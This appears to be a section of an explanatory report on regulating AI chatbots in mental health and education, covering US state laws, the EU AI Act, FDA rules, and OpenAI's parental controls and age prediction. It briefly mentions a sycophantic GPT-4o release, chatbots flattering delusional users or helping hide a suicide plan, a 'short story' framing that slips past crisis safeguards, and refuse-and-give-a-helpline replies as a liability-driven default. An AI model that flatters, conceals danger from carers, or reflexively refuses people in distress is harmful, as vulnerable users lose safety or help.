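American states have legislated faster than Congress. Most of their laws either restrict what companies may offer as therapy or set minimum safeguards for companion chatbots.

| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, AI therapy | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and AI may not conduct it |
| New York, AI companions | November 2025 | Detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help; remind them regularly that they aren't talking to a person |
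| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Maintain and publish a procedure for suicidal users; extra protection for known minors |
| California, health licences | January 2026 | AI must not imply that it holds a health professional's licence |
| Washington, companion chatbots | January 2027 | Limits on manipulative techniques that keep minors talking |

Illinois lets therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. But AI may not make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or write treatment plans that a professional hasn't reviewed. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. The law applies to services that companies offer as therapy, so people in Illinois can still talk to ChatGPT about personal problems such as a divorce.

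California's companion chatbot law probably covers ChatGPT. It applies to programs that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes like customer service. When a company knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that it isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

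The law requires a company to have a procedure for suicidal users, but it sets no limit on how often that procedure may fail. A chatbot could follow a published procedure and still miss a suicidal user who presents a request as help with a "short story". From July 2027, companies must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, which will give outsiders some figures to compare.

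### Education in the EU and medical devices

The EU's AI Act regulates AI in education according to how institutions use it. It classes systems as high-risk if they are meant to decide admissions, assess what students have learned, steer them to a level of education or watch for cheating during tests. Such systems need risk management, technical records and human oversight, among other things. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned most systems that infer students' emotions.

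A school's use of ChatGPT to mark exams is probably high-risk under the Act, but a student's use of it to understand photosynthesis is not. It is less clear whether a teacher's use of an AI detector on homework is high-risk, because the clause on cheating refers to tests. The Act therefore mainly covers decisions that institutions make about students and does little to address whether using a chatbot leaves students knowing less.

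Medical regulators also start from a product's purpose. In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this largely by the maker's claims. An app marketed as a treatment for depression normally needs the agency's permission, while one marketed for relaxation usually doesn't. In November 2025, when an FDA advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency hadn't authorised any.

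Chatbots designed as mental health treatments are at a disadvantage because they have to meet FDA requirements. Woebot's founder attributed its closure in 2025 largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting them. ChatGPT avoids these requirements as long as OpenAI doesn't present it as a treatment, even though it has far more users in distress than Woebot ever had.

### Parental controls and age prediction

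OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, switch off voice, memory or image generation, and stop OpenAI from training its models on the teenager's chats. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may alert them if its reviewers see signs of serious danger.

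These controls depend on a parent who knows about them and a teenager who cooperates. Teenagers can use ChatGPT without logging in, or they can unlink their accounts, although the parent is notified if they unlink. Adam Raine's parents thought he was using ChatGPT for homework, and parents in that position have little reason to set up crisis alerts.

In January 2026, OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which works without a parent's involvement. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from signs such as the age of the account, the times of day the person is active and the age they gave. ChatGPT applies its teenage settings if the user appears to be under 18 or the estimate is uncertain. An adult wrongly given these settings can prove their age with a selfie or identity document.

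As with AI detectors, the errors depend on the threshold and the size of each group. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are under 18, and the system misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so a third of the 135,000 people with teenage settings would be adults. With a stricter threshold, the system would catch more minors but also ask more adults for a photograph of their face.

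The two independent reports mentioned earlier, on ChatGPT for Teens and on its alerts to parents, were both unfavourable. Such tests show that particular safeguards fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary use or whether teenagers are safer than before.

### Would stricter rules help people or cut them off?

Supporters of stricter rules can point out that OpenAI released ChatGPT without testing it as a source of emotional support, and that it published plans for better crisis safeguards on the day the Raines filed their suit. It also launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite some testers' doubts. A law requiring independent tests before each major release, with published failure rates, would give companies a reason to find such problems earlier. Lawsuits can also do this, but only after someone has been harmed, and they may take years.

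Opponents worry about people who have no other help. If every mention of despair exposes a company to a lawsuit, its safest reply is to give a helpline number and refuse to continue. Someone who has already called the helpline, or is afraid to, might then stop talking to anyone. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument about children in October 2025, when he vetoed a bill that would have barred companion chatbots for minors unless the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He feared the bill would amount to a complete ban.

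The evidence on benefits weakens this objection. ChatGPT reduced depression only slightly in trials, so losing it would probably do the average user little harm, though it might harm some people a great deal. And many of the proposed safeguards wouldn't take it away from anyone. A chatbot can stop flattering a delusional user, or refuse to help hide a suicide plan from a parent, and still continue the conversation.

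Bans on AI therapy most affect companies that openly offer it, some of which run trials and employ clinicians, while people in distress can still turn to general-purpose chatbots that aren't offered as therapy. Rules based on how a chatbot responds when a user is in danger would cover both kinds of product.
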